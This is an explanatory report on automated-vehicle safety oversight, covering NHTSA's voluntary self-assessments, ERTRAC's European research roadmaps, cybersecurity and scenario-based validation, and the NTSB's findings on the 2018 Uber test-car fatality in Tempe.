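| 10. Data recording | Keeping enough data to reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| 11. Consumer education and training | Teaching staff, dealers and buyers what the system can and cannot do | 45 |
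| 12. Federal, state and local laws | Following traffic law, and knowing when safety requires an exception | 85 |

The hours cover only the writing, not the engineering, but they suggest that NHTSA expects companies to publish much less about cybersecurity than about traffic law.

For system safety, the U.S. Department of Transportation encourages a design process that aims at an ADS "free of unreasonable safety risks" and uses industry standards such as ISO 26262. The company should consider a hazard analysis of the ADS, the vehicle around it and, where relevant, the wider transport system. It should describe its backup systems and its plans for malfunctions, and link its design decisions to the assessed risks. It should test each decision in both the subsystem and the complete vehicle. For the taxi that brakes hard on an empty motorway, engineers would record the hazard, the decision to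 use two independent channels and the tests of those channels, so that a colleague could later trace the links between them.

Fallback covers what happens when the system cannot continue driving. The ADS should be able to detect that it has malfunctioned, is working in a degraded state or has left its design domain. It can then alert a driver, if there is one, or reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The department warns companies to allow for drivers who are drowsy, drunk or not paying attention, whatever the law requires of them. It does not specify how quickly the car must react or how long it may take to stop.

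For validation, the department wants tests of ordinary driving, crash avoidance and fallback. A company should consider how much simulation and track testing it needs before going on the road, and it may run all the tests itself. The guidance sets no minimum mileage, fixed set of scenarios or acceptable failure rate, so a company could truthfully write that it had considered validation whether it had simulated a thousand miles or a billion.

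For cybersecurity, the department again encourages companies to follow a systematic development process that includes a risk assessment, and to document their design choices, analyses and tests. It refers them to advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SAE International, NHTSA, the carmakers' associations and Auto-ISAC. It says companies should report attacks and weaknesses to Auto-ISAC, even if they are not members, and prepare a plan for responding to incidents. They should also insist that suppliers build security into their parts, and begin their own security work before those parts arrive.

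### Similar wording, separate work

Elements 1 and 7 both recommend systems engineering, which means designing the vehicle as a whole instead of part by part, and a risk assessment that covers the ADS, the vehicle and the wider transport system. The wording of element 7 makes cybersecurity a branch of safety, since the department asks companies to minimise "risks to safety, including those due to cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities". An attack therefore matters for the same reason as a failed sensor, because it may hurt someone. Stealing a passenger's travel history would not count, and no other element covers it properly because privacy is no longer on the list.

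The differences are mostly in how much help engineers get. The department could name a standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, but for attacks it could only name organisations whose advice might be useful, because ISO/SAE 21434 was not published until four years later. It asks for the risk assessment in element 7 to be "ongoing", which makes sense because attacks can change quickly, but does not use that word for the hazard analysis in element 1. The guidance has no separate element for SOTIF, which also had no standard yet. A camera that works but fails to recognise a half-hidden stop sign would come under the detection and validation elements.

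The department did not ask anyone to bring the two assessments together. The fallback element covers malfunctions, degraded operation and conditions outside the design domain, but does not mention attacks. A company could therefore work through all 12 elements without deciding what its taxi should do if it detected an intruder in its network. The tests listed under validation cover driving and do not include trying to hack the car. A careful company could still analyse faults and attacks jointly, and the matching language would give it a good reason to. But a company that gave the elements to two teams that never met would have followed the guidance just as well.

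The guidance also sets no threshold, so each company decides for itself when the remaining risk is small enough. It allows an independent third party to do the testing but does not recommend one. The department encourages independent assessment only in element 12, which covers situations where the car has to break a traffic law to stay safe, for example by crossing a double line. It is hard to see why these situations need independent assessment more than braking does.

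### How a company assesses itself

A company can publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment to tell the public how it deals with the 12 elements. For each element, the department suggests that the company state either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. The 2016 option of admitting that the car "does not meet" the guidance is gone, as is the signature. This is a considerable loss, because a company that thought about an independent security test and decided against it could truthfully say it had "considered" security.

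The 2016 letter would have gone to NHTSA's lawyers, but the self-assessment is for the public, especially state officials and consumers, so the department tells companies to leave out confidential business information and keep the document concise. The department does not approve the documents, and companies do not have to publish one, even before testing. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which the agency wrote in 2025 to justify continuing the scheme, confirm that there is no penalty for not publishing and no required format. Companies have either put a general safety page on their website or published something closer to a brochure.

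To help companies start, NHTSA published its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, which works through one element, crashworthiness, for an imaginary Level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. NHTSA suggests that the maker summarise its crash simulations, physical tests and benchmarks. It also suggests that the maker explain how it protects people if the seats are in an unusual arrangement, cover child seats if children will ride in the vehicle, and describe how it tries to reduce injuries to pedestrians.

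These headings are sensible, but NHTSA asks only for summaries and sets no pass mark, so a manufacturer could list its benchmarks without revealing whether the vehicle met them. Crashworthiness is also the easiest element to illustrate, since engineers have run crash tests for decades and federal standards cover much of the subject. A company deciding what to write about machine learning software or an attack on its fleet would get little help from a crashworthiness example.

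### Who has published

Companies were slow to publish self-assessments. Consumer Watchdog complained in the first months, in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, that only Waymo had produced one. On 20 October 2017 NHTSA held a public meeting (described in its *Automated Driving Systems*) to hear what made disclosure difficult. Participants recommended a central list of the documents, which the agency then set up. Its press release *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* also praised companies that had published assessments. By June 2019, 16 disclosures were available, according to NHTSA slides on NIST's website.

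NHTSA's current index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Ford, GM and Nvidia. It lists nine more, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, without links because their old links no longer worked. NHTSA warns that being listed does not mean the government endorses or approves what a company has written.

Tesla, which has its own robotaxi programme, is in neither list. BMW is also missing, although it published a self-assessment, which the Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* discusses. A company's absence from the index, the obvious place to look, therefore doesn't prove that it published nothing.

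In its 2025 notice, NHTSA estimated how many companies could have published a self-assessment. It combined its own index with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had reported incidents to the agency, then excluded those no longer operating in the United States. Of the 59 companies left, 27 had published. The agency also expects far fewer disclosures than before. Its previous official estimate was 20 a year, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Transportation request. That would have come to 60 over the three-year approval period, more than one for every company it could find.

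| | Earlier estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures per year | 20 | 4 |
| Hours per disclosure | 600 | 600 |
| Total hours per year | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Total labour cost per year | $1,168,320 | $282,384 |

Each document costs about $70,600, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason why 32 companies have not published one. NHTSA mentions that some may not be mature enough and that others work in partnerships. Some may see no advantage in publishing, since competitors, journalists and lawyers can quote a disclosure and the company receives only a link on a government website in return.

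Even the estimate of four a year may be too high. NHTSA calculated it from the dates of past disclosures, but it dated only one to 2018 and one to 2019, and left six undated. That record cannot be complete if 16 were available by June 2019. Perhaps the agency dated whichever version it found at each link and so counted revised documents as new. Ford, for instance, issued a new version of its 2018 report in June 2021, as Automotive Fleet's *Ford Updates Safety Self-Assessment for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) reported. Yet NHTSA wrote in 2025 that it was not aware of any company that had updated its full self-assessment.

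If updates really are that rare, most of the documents are of historical interest. Developers change their software often, so a report from several years ago may describe a system that is no longer in use. The 2016 policy would have called for a new letter after a significant change to the car, but the 2017 guidance states only that companies "will presumably wish to update these documents over time".

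### What the documents contain

Published comparisons of the self-assessments have been small. Traffic Technology Today, a trade magazine, compared the first three, from Waymo, Ford and GM, and found that the companies were taking very similar approaches. All three were testing Level 4 vehicles within a fixed area of a city that they had mapped in detail in three dimensions. With a sample of three, the comparison mainly shows that the early leaders shared a business plan. It does not show whose vehicle was safer, which the self-assessments were unlikely to reveal.

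The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research organisation, examined BMW's self-assessment when 19 companies had published one. BMW covered all 12 elements, with small changes to the wording. It was only the second company to write specifically about a Level 3 system, and the Eno Center learned more about how such a system might work. Explaining an unfamiliar design to outsiders is probably the best use of a self-assessment. The Consumer Watchdog group thought Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety analysis.

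Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, told NHTSA that companies should say in their self-assessments where they will publish their crash data and exposure data, such as the miles their vehicles have driven. With both, outsiders could calculate crash rates and compare them with a company's claims. NHTSA did not make the change, explaining in its supporting statement that it would first have to revise the 2017 guidance. No revision was under way in early 2025, though the agency has since planned a successor to the guidance.

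### Whether flexibility needs to mean no review

The department had good reason to leave so much open because, as it pointed out, no single standard existed in 2017 for measuring a company's approach. A delivery robot without seats has little in common with a motorway system for private cars, and a detailed rule based on one design could have blocked a safer one.

NHTSA had explained in 2016 why it is hard to write a government driving test as an alternative to self-assessment. The law requires safety standards to be objective. Under an interpretation from the 1970s, this means that a test must give identical results whenever the conditions are the same. So the agency would have to fix the route and place each dummy pedestrian at a known spot. A manufacturer could then program its car to slow down at those spots, whether or not its sensors could see anybody. NHTSA wanted the power to vary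 its tests, because emissions testing had already shown that companies cheat. It believed it had this power but would have liked Congress to confirm it.

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reported that companies, universities and research institutes had still not settled on a preferred way to evaluate automated vehicles.

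All of this is a good argument against a numerical threshold in 2017, but a much weaker one against review. Even without an agreed figure for acceptable risk, an outside engineer can ask to see the hazard analysis, notice that it omits motorways, and demand an explanation. The absence of a standard also does not explain why publication should be optional. NHTSA's 2016 plan would have made a letter compulsory while leaving companies completely free in design.

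Without review, a company's choice of facts is a problem even if every sentence in its self-assessment is true. Suppose the taxi company writes that it follows ISO 26262, has considered NIST's cybersecurity advice and has run millions of simulated miles. A reader cannot tell whether the engineers fixed the unwanted braking, how easily somebody could forge a braking command, or how many of those simulated miles ended in a crash. A company with poor results could publish the same paragraph as one with excellent results. The documents are supposed to build public trust, but they may not. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (Widen and Koopman, 2022) argues that the industry's efforts to promote trust have created concern instead of comfort.

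Federal crash investigators have asked NHTSA to judge whether self-assessments are adequate, but it has declined. It does use the documents as a basis for research meetings, where it can learn more about a company's testing and safety case. According to the agency, states that require permits for automated vehicles review the self-assessments before issuing a permit. This arrangement is awkward because state officials may be reviewing safety documents that no federal engineer has checked, while the Department of Transportation wants states to leave the regulation of design and performance to the federal government.

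## 2015 to 2026: the European road research roadmaps

While the U.S. Department of Transportation was shortening its list of what companies might disclose, European carmakers, suppliers, road operators and researchers were identifying what they still needed to learn through ERTRAC, the road research council. ERTRAC published roadmaps for automated driving in 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2022, and updated one chapter in 2024. The roadmaps discuss safety at length, but ERTRAC writes them mainly to influence which research receives public money.

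### How a roadmap comes about

According to ERTRAC's announcement, *final Automated Driving roadmap published* (2015), a task force of over 80 experts spent a year on the first edition. That edition, ERTRAC's *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015), is dated 21 July 2015, two days before Fiat Chrysler filed its recall of the hackable Jeep. A permanent working group later took over, and in 2019 and 2022 its four leaders came from BMW, Volvo Group, the supplier Bosch and the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG.

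ERTRAC handed out a draft of the 2017 edition at a Brussels conference in April, invited comments, and released the final version in Strasbourg on 20 June. Some of the material came from CARTRE, a two-year project with €3 million in funding. At the launch, Aertsens, Krosse and colleagues (2017) explained in *ERTRAC/CARTRE Roadmap* that the project's 36 partners wrote position papers on the research they thought necessary.

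The first edition ends with four draft proposals for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. ERTRAC expected €15 million for a framework for safe automated road transport, €20–30 million for a cross-border trial of Level 3 cars and €15 million for platoons of lorries that follow each other closely. It gave no figure for a demonstration of driverless urban transport. The requests were fairly successful. ERTRAC's *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) notes that earlier editions had "strongly promoted" L3Pilot for cars and ENSEMBLE for lorries, both of which the EU was by then funding. By 2020 the EU's calls for automated road transport had provided over €300 million.

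L3Pilot tested Level 3 driving on motorways and in traffic jams in several countries. ENSEMBLE ran platoons of lorries from different brands at lower levels of automation, although ERTRAC had also asked in 2015 for work on self-driving lorries.

So the people who list the unanswered questions often hope to be paid for answering them. They probably know the questions better than anyone else, but they are unlikely to conclude that a technology isn't worth the money.

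The roadmaps do not legally bind manufacturers, even where they are worded like rules. In 2019 ERTRAC wrote that in-vehicle systems "must be designed" to be secure against cyber attacks, but it did not specify which attackers the systems should withstand or how to test them. ERTRAC's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022) states in a disclaimer that it does not commit the European Commission, any national or local authority, or even any individual ERTRAC member.

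The 2019 charts show when ERTRAC expected each technology to reach readiness levels 7 to 9, which range from a prototype demonstrated in real operation to a proven system. The charts do not include predictions of when an authority would approve each technology.

Much of the 2019 chapter on challenges consists of questions, such as how to achieve acceptable test coverage in a reasonable time when real traffic varies endlessly. The companies building the cars had no agreed answer in 2019, although admitting such gaps is also part of applying for research grants.

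### Where cybersecurity appears

The table shows the main places where ERTRAC dealt with each subject, with section numbers in brackets. The 2017 column follows the research areas that *Support the European R&I eco-system around connected & automated driving* (di Paola-Galloni, 2017) presented alongside the April draft.

| Subject | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety validation | Own section (6.6) | Own area | Own section (5.5) | Own section (4.3) |
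| Functional safety | Perception (6.1), validation (6.6) | No area of its own | Regulation (5.3), infrastructure (5.8) | Subsection of infrastructure (4.1.3.2) |
| Cybersecurity | Public acceptance (6.4), validation (6.6), infrastructure (6.7) | Topic under passenger cars | Infrastructure (5.8), in-vehicle technology (5.9) | Subsection of infrastructure (4.1.3.3), development tools (4.2.2), a question under validation (4.3.2) |
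| Connectivity | Infrastructure (6.7) | Own area | Part of infrastructure (5.8) | Part of infrastructure (4.1) |
| AI | No section | Own area, with big data | Own section, with big data (5.7) | Own section, with data (4.4) |

ERTRAC did not make cybersecurity a main research area in any edition. In 2015 it mentioned cybersecurity in three sections, each for a different reason: customers might worry about it, validation should cover data security and system integrity, and insecure communication could expose vehicles to criminals or terrorists.

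The 2015 funding proposals handled cybersecurity less sensibly. Researchers in the framework project were to work out how to assess the safety of automated vehicles, but they had no task on attacks. The Level 3 trial was to meet all security requirements and protect the system against "any threats". Nobody can show that a car withstands every possible threat, so the British Standards Institution suggested choosing which attackers a system should resist.

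Cybersecurity was not one of the 11 challenges that ERTRAC (2017) set out in its April presentation, though di Paola-Galloni listed it with data architectures among the research topics for passenger cars. It does not appear in the corresponding lists for lorries and urban vehicles. Its omission for lorries is odd, because the first lorry in a platoon transmits its braking by radio to the lorries close behind it, and a forged message could be at least as dangerous as in a car. The presentation also mentions cybersecurity as an existing funding scheme to which automated driving should link, so ERTRAC may have expected specialists elsewhere to do much of the work.

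By 2019, ERTRAC's roadmap no longer covered cybersecurity in its section on safety validation. It dealt with the subject mainly under infrastructure and connectivity, where a question about ensuring functional safety under ISO 26262 is followed by a vague one, "How to handle the cyber security challenge?" A better question in the same section is about protecting sensor and control data from end to end. When a roadside camera sends a warning to a taxi, an encrypted radio link is of little use if an intruder has already changed the warning inside the camera.

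The 2022 edition has a short subsection called "IT Trust and Security" in its infrastructure chapter. Under validation, ERTRAC mentions cybersecurity only once, when it lists carbon neutrality, cybersecurity, privacy and ethics as considerations in designing automated driving and asks, "should virtual validation also integrate these societal expectations?" Cybersecurity does not belong in that list, because a car with high emissions can still brake for a cyclist, but an attacker who takes over its driving computer can stop it from braking. By then, a UN regulation already made managing cyber risks a condition of approval in the countries applying it.

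### A road that helps to drive

ERTRAC shifted its cybersecurity focus towards infrastructure because it expected vehicles to depend more on the road. In 2019 it adopted a scale from the EU research project INFRAMIX that rates sections of road by how much they support automated driving. The levels run from E to A, and each adds to the support provided by the one before. ERTRAC does not discuss attacks level by level, but the last column of the table gives an obvious example of an attack for each.

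| Level | What the road provides | What false data could do |
|---|---|---|
| E | Ordinary signs and markings | There is no digital data to falsify |
| D | A digital map with permanent signs | Remove a stop sign from the map |
| C | Current roadworks, incidents, weather and variable signs | Hide a closed lane |
| B | The detailed traffic situation in real time | Invent or hide a stopped lorry |
| A | Advice on speed, distance and lane | Send two cars into the same gap |

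Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a lorry that has broken down on a foggy motorway. The taxi's sensors reach 50 metres. The taxi needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h it would need 65 metres to stop, so it would hit the lorry at almost 50 km/h. Using only its own sensors, it can safely drive at no more than 78 km/h. If a roadside camera reports the lorry while the taxi is still far enough away, the taxi can safely drive at 90 km/h.

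The taxi's safety now depends on the camera. If the camera fails and the taxi does not detect the failure, the taxi will be driving 12 km/h too fast. This is why ERTRAC argued in 2022 that engineers have to assess functional safety for vehicles and infrastructure together, as well as for each component. ERTRAC does not explain who should do this when a carmaker builds the taxi, a road operator owns the camera and a telecoms company runs the network between them. Engineers begin an ISO 26262 analysis by defining the system, and here no single company controls all of it.

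ERTRAC also identified a technical conflict, because the more information the roadside sends, the longer it may take to arrive. At 90 km/h, the taxi travels 2.5 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. ERTRAC puts the life of digital infrastructure at 8 to 15 years, so a camera installed in 2022 could still be sending information to cars in 2037, and someone would have to keep fixing its security holes until then.

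### Learning only at headquarters

ERTRAC's 2015 roadmap had no section on AI. By 2019, ERTRAC considered AI the key technology for interpreting traffic, "with no alternative", and asked how engineers could validate it and how long training data would remain valid. When ERTRAC announced the 2022 edition, it highlighted AI, data and infrastructure.

In the 2022 edition, ERTRAC argues that cars should not learn on their own, because nobody can check whether each one is learning something sensible. Instead, they should send useful data to the developer, which improves the software centrally, validates it and then updates the whole fleet. ERTRAC also wants neural networks to indicate reliably how far the vehicle can trust their output.

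Running the same software in every car makes testing easier, because engineers can examine one version instead of thousands. However, one undetected error, or one attack on the update system, can then reach every car. ERTRAC recommended end-to-end encryption for updates and warned that a new function may invalidate a vehicle's existing authorisation. It noted that a concept for handling this still had to be developed.

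### The Commission's agenda and the partnership

The European Commission's *STRIA Roadmap on Connected and Automated Transport* (2019) is a research agenda for road, rail and waterborne transport. It develops a strategy first published in 2017. The Commission's research department initiated the roadmap, but experts in industry, universities and national authorities provided most of the content.

ERTRAC used it for its own 2019 edition, and Gereon Meyer, one of the Commission's rapporteurs, later helped draft the 2022 edition. Agreement between the two sets of documents is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

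In June 2021 the Commission and an association of companies, researchers and public bodies formed a partnership on connected, cooperative and automated mobility (CCAM). Its Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda covers the period to 2030, and the partnership updated it in 2023. Gräter and colleagues describe the agenda as the partnership's reference document, with research priorities, expected impacts and performance indicators.

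The partnership gives validation its own cluster and places cybersecurity in another, with AI and other key enabling technologies. This gives security researchers a clearer place than ERTRAC's infrastructure chapter did, but still separates them from the people who develop the tests. The EU divided its funding the same way, supporting SUNRISE, a safety assurance project, through a call on validation, and CONNECT, a project on trust in shared data, through a call on cybersecurity.

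Since then the emphasis has shifted towards deploying vehicles on the road. In March 2024 ERTRAC (2024) updated its chapter on use cases, partly to identify candidates for large demonstrations. That June, Gräter and colleagues proposed selecting them by asking whether the technology is nearly finished, which problem it solves, who will pay, and who has to cooperate for the service to continue after the project. These questions are useful for avoiding more shuttle bus pilots that end when their grants do, but they do not cover whether anyone has tested the vehicle's resistance to hacking. The CCAM Association's *What is CCAM?* page records that in January 2026 the association welcomed a joint EU vision for automotive research, whose title concerns technological competitiveness.

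### Testing by scenario

A company would have to drive its automated taxis about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show by driving alone, with 95% confidence, that they have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. It might have to start again after a major software update. ERTRAC considered even several million kilometres of driving with prototypes unsustainable. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations that matter instead of waiting for them to occur.

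HEADSTART, an EU project that began in 2019, set out to extend this method to cybersecurity, communication and positioning. These belong in the same test as the driving, because a taxi could pass separate tests of its radio, positioning and brakes and still hit the lorry on the foggy motorway. If the camera's message arrives when the taxi is 200 metres from the lorry, the taxi has about five seconds to spare before it has to brake, and a slow network can use up that time. A positioning error of 3.5 metres can make the lorry appear to be in the wrong lane, so that the taxi swerves into it. An attacker can also block the message.

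SUNRISE, which followed in 2022, developed a safety assurance framework that leads from a scenario database to a decision about the vehicle.

The engineers first search the database for scenarios that fit the taxi's operational design domain. "Stopped lorry in fog" is a general description, so they add ranges for the taxi's speed, the visibility, the lorry's position, the message delay and the positioning error. If they choose ten values for each, they have 100,000 specific cases.

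Engineers next allocate the cases to test environments. At ten minutes each, 100,000 cases would occupy a test track day and night for almost two years. If each case took one minute to simulate, a thousand simulations running in parallel could finish them all in under two hours. It therefore makes sense to simulate nearly all the cases and run only a few on the track, including some that the taxi barely survives. Engineers can also connect the taxi's real communication unit to simulated traffic, which lets them attack the unit without endangering anyone.

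They then run the tests and compare each result with criteria they set beforehand, such as no collision and no unnecessary emergency braking. They also use the track results to check the simulator. If the real sensors detect the lorry at 40 metres and the simulated ones at 50, the engineers have to correct the model and repeat the affected simulations.

The next step is to assess coverage. Engineers can calculate whether the tests have explored the chosen ranges well enough, but they can only estimate whether the database contains everything that happens on real roads. A high coverage figure may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If the tests cover 99.9% of the roadside warnings that taxis receive, and each taxi in a fleet of 10,000 receives one warning a day, the fleet will meet about ten untested situations every day.

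Finally, someone decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Test results are only part of that evidence. The UN's multi-pillar assessment method, for example, combines testing with audits and monitoring on the road.

In 2022 ERTRAC listed many of the problems such a method has to solve. Researchers had recorded dangerous situations in different countries and data formats, but nobody had settled how to merge the records, who would own the result or who would pay to keep it current. It was also unclear how a limited catalogue of tests could prove that a vehicle met its safety target.

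*Moving beyond validation* (Rodríguez, Kitson and Pilz, 2026), presented at a congress in Istanbul in April 2026, describes SYNERGIES and CERTAIN. SYNERGIES is a project that links scenario collections in a European data space. CERTAIN adds harmonised validation methods and an assessment of trustworthy AI to the safety assurance framework.

The method handles cybersecurity less well than HEADSTART's aim suggests. Engineers can and should add blocked or forged messages to scenarios, but SUNRISE's sequence of database, allocation, test, coverage and decision has no separate step for finding out what an attacker might do. That has to come from a threat analysis, such as the one in ISO/SAE 21434. The coverage figure also loses much of its meaning, because it reflects how often situations arise in ordinary traffic, while an attacker would look for the 0.1% that nobody tested.

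### Whether to believe a roadside camera

In its subsection on trust and security, ERTRAC wanted data links that let the receiver verify who sent a message, detect any changes to it, and rely on the service being available, and that prevent the sender from later denying having sent it. These requirements are sensible, but a message can meet all of them and still be false. For example, an attacker who has taken over a roadside camera could make it send correctly signed messages reporting that an occupied road is empty.

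CONNECT worked on this problem. Its researchers used subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that keeps doubt separate from disbelief. An opinion about the camera consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. A base rate *a* states how far to trust such a source in the absence of any evidence. The expected trustworthiness is

*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*

For example, the camera may have passed a recent software check, but no passing vehicle has yet confirmed its report of a clear road. The taxi might assign a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With a base rate of 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Belief then rises and uncertainty falls if two other cars confirm that the road is clear, while disbelief rises if their sensors contradict the camera.

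The taxi compares the result with the level of trust that an action requires. Relying on the camera's report to drive at 90 km/h in fog might require 0.95, because a false report could kill someone. If the result were 0.75, the taxi would slow to 78 km/h, where its own sensors are enough. It would lose a little time but would not have to determine whether the camera is broken, hacked or right.

Choosing the numbers is harder than doing the calculation. The required level depends on how much harm a false message could do, which the safety team knows from its hazard analysis, while the evidence about the camera comes from the security team. If either team guesses, the formula will still produce a precise-looking result. Several hacked cars could also send matching false reports, so the taxi should not treat reports from cars running the same software as independent. Even so, CONNECT's approach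 gives safety and security engineers a shared decision to work on, unlike ERTRAC's separate subsections.

### Connected roads and American companies

The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance, subtitled "A Vision for Safety", is for companies, and each of its 12 elements is something a company can address for its own vehicle. ERTRAC's 2022 roadmap is for those who fund and organise research. In its vision for 2050, every vehicle on the relevant road network has a permanent real-time connection, and traffic managers can support individual manoeuvres.

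A practical advantage of the American approach is that a company can start without waiting for anyone to rebuild the roads. In 2015 ERTRAC expected highly automated vehicles to enter the market between 2020 and 2025. In 2022, while Waymo was building up its driverless taxi service, ERTRAC still found international type approval rules for Level 4 "almost completely missing".

However, ERTRAC left open whether roads should be connected everywhere. In 2019 it asked whether a vehicle should be able to cope with any road, and in 2022 it wanted automated vehicles on country roads to depend less on perfect infrastructure. Rural connections are often poor, and a taxi that needs roadside cameras is of little use on roads without them.

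Compared with the European approach, the American one has a gap. The 2017 guidance encourages companies to consider the wider transport system in their risk assessments, but a company can only describe the parts it knows about. If its automated taxi relies on data from a city's traffic lights, the self-assessment may explain how the taxi checks the signal but not whether the city has secured the control cabinet at the junction, and American cities do not have to publish self-assessments of their traffic lights.

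ERTRAC identified this as a shared problem but left how to divide responsibility to later research and regulation. Gräter and colleagues wanted officials to develop type approval and road rules alongside the large demonstrations. Regulators could then learn from vehicles on real roads before writing the rules, provided the projects record failures as carefully as successes.

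## 2018 to 2021: a fatal test crash and the dispute over voluntary guidance

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own ADS in the car, a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

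The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot write rules. Uber gave the agency the car's data, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the system's decisions to within a fraction of a second.

### What the system detected

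The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, just under the speed limit. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The ADS tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
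| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

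The ADS generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would not move. Whenever an object's classification changed, the ADS also discarded its previous positions. The software therefore treated a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects, none of them heading for the car. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her speed. But Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

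The ADS recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the crash was a SOTIF problem, which a hazard analysis limited to malfunctions would have missed. But Uber knew about the hazard of people crossing outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

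### Why the car did not brake

The ADS recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but was designed not to brake for the next second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not warn her when the delay began.

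After the second had passed, the ADS would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

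A rough calculation suggests that the ADS's late recognition of the emergency was a bigger problem than the one-second delay. When the ADS recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left. If it had immediately braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With the new limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h, but the system would have had to recognise the danger earlier to avoid hitting her.

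The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These are best-case figures from the company that built the system, and they assume that the sensors worked ideally. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so both problems had been solvable.

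Switching off Volvo's system broke no federal rule, because no federal standard required cars to have automatic emergency braking.

### The operator and the company

The operator was therefore the only remaining protection. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

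Four days later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site at night and could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety practices, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

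The operator deserves blame, but Uber had made her inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, it put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber should have recognized from that many cases that it had a general problem. People tend to stop watching a machine that seldom needs their help, a tendency researchers call automation complacency.

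Uber's testing division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Uber therefore lacked a safety management system, the organised processes a company uses to find and control risks. Such a system would have made someone responsible for working out what would stop the car if both the software and the operator missed a pedestrian. Uber began setting up a safety management system after the crash and expected to finish by 2024.

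### A compulsory self-assessment

Uber did not have to show anyone a safety plan before testing in Arizona. An order that the state's governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement about safety and legal compliance. The requirement did not apply to Uber because its cars had an operator. The state also had no process for checking the statements.

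In December 2019, the NTSB sent NHTSA two recommendations and asked for a reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). The first was to require a self-assessment from every company that was testing, or planned to test, a developmental ADS on public roads. The second was to evaluate these documents continually and determine whether they included appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the operator's attention. The NTSB asked Arizona to go further by requiring an application that a group of experts would review before the state granted a permit.

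NHTSA declined to evaluate the documents, and they were still voluntary in 2025, so neither recommendation had taken effect more than five years later.

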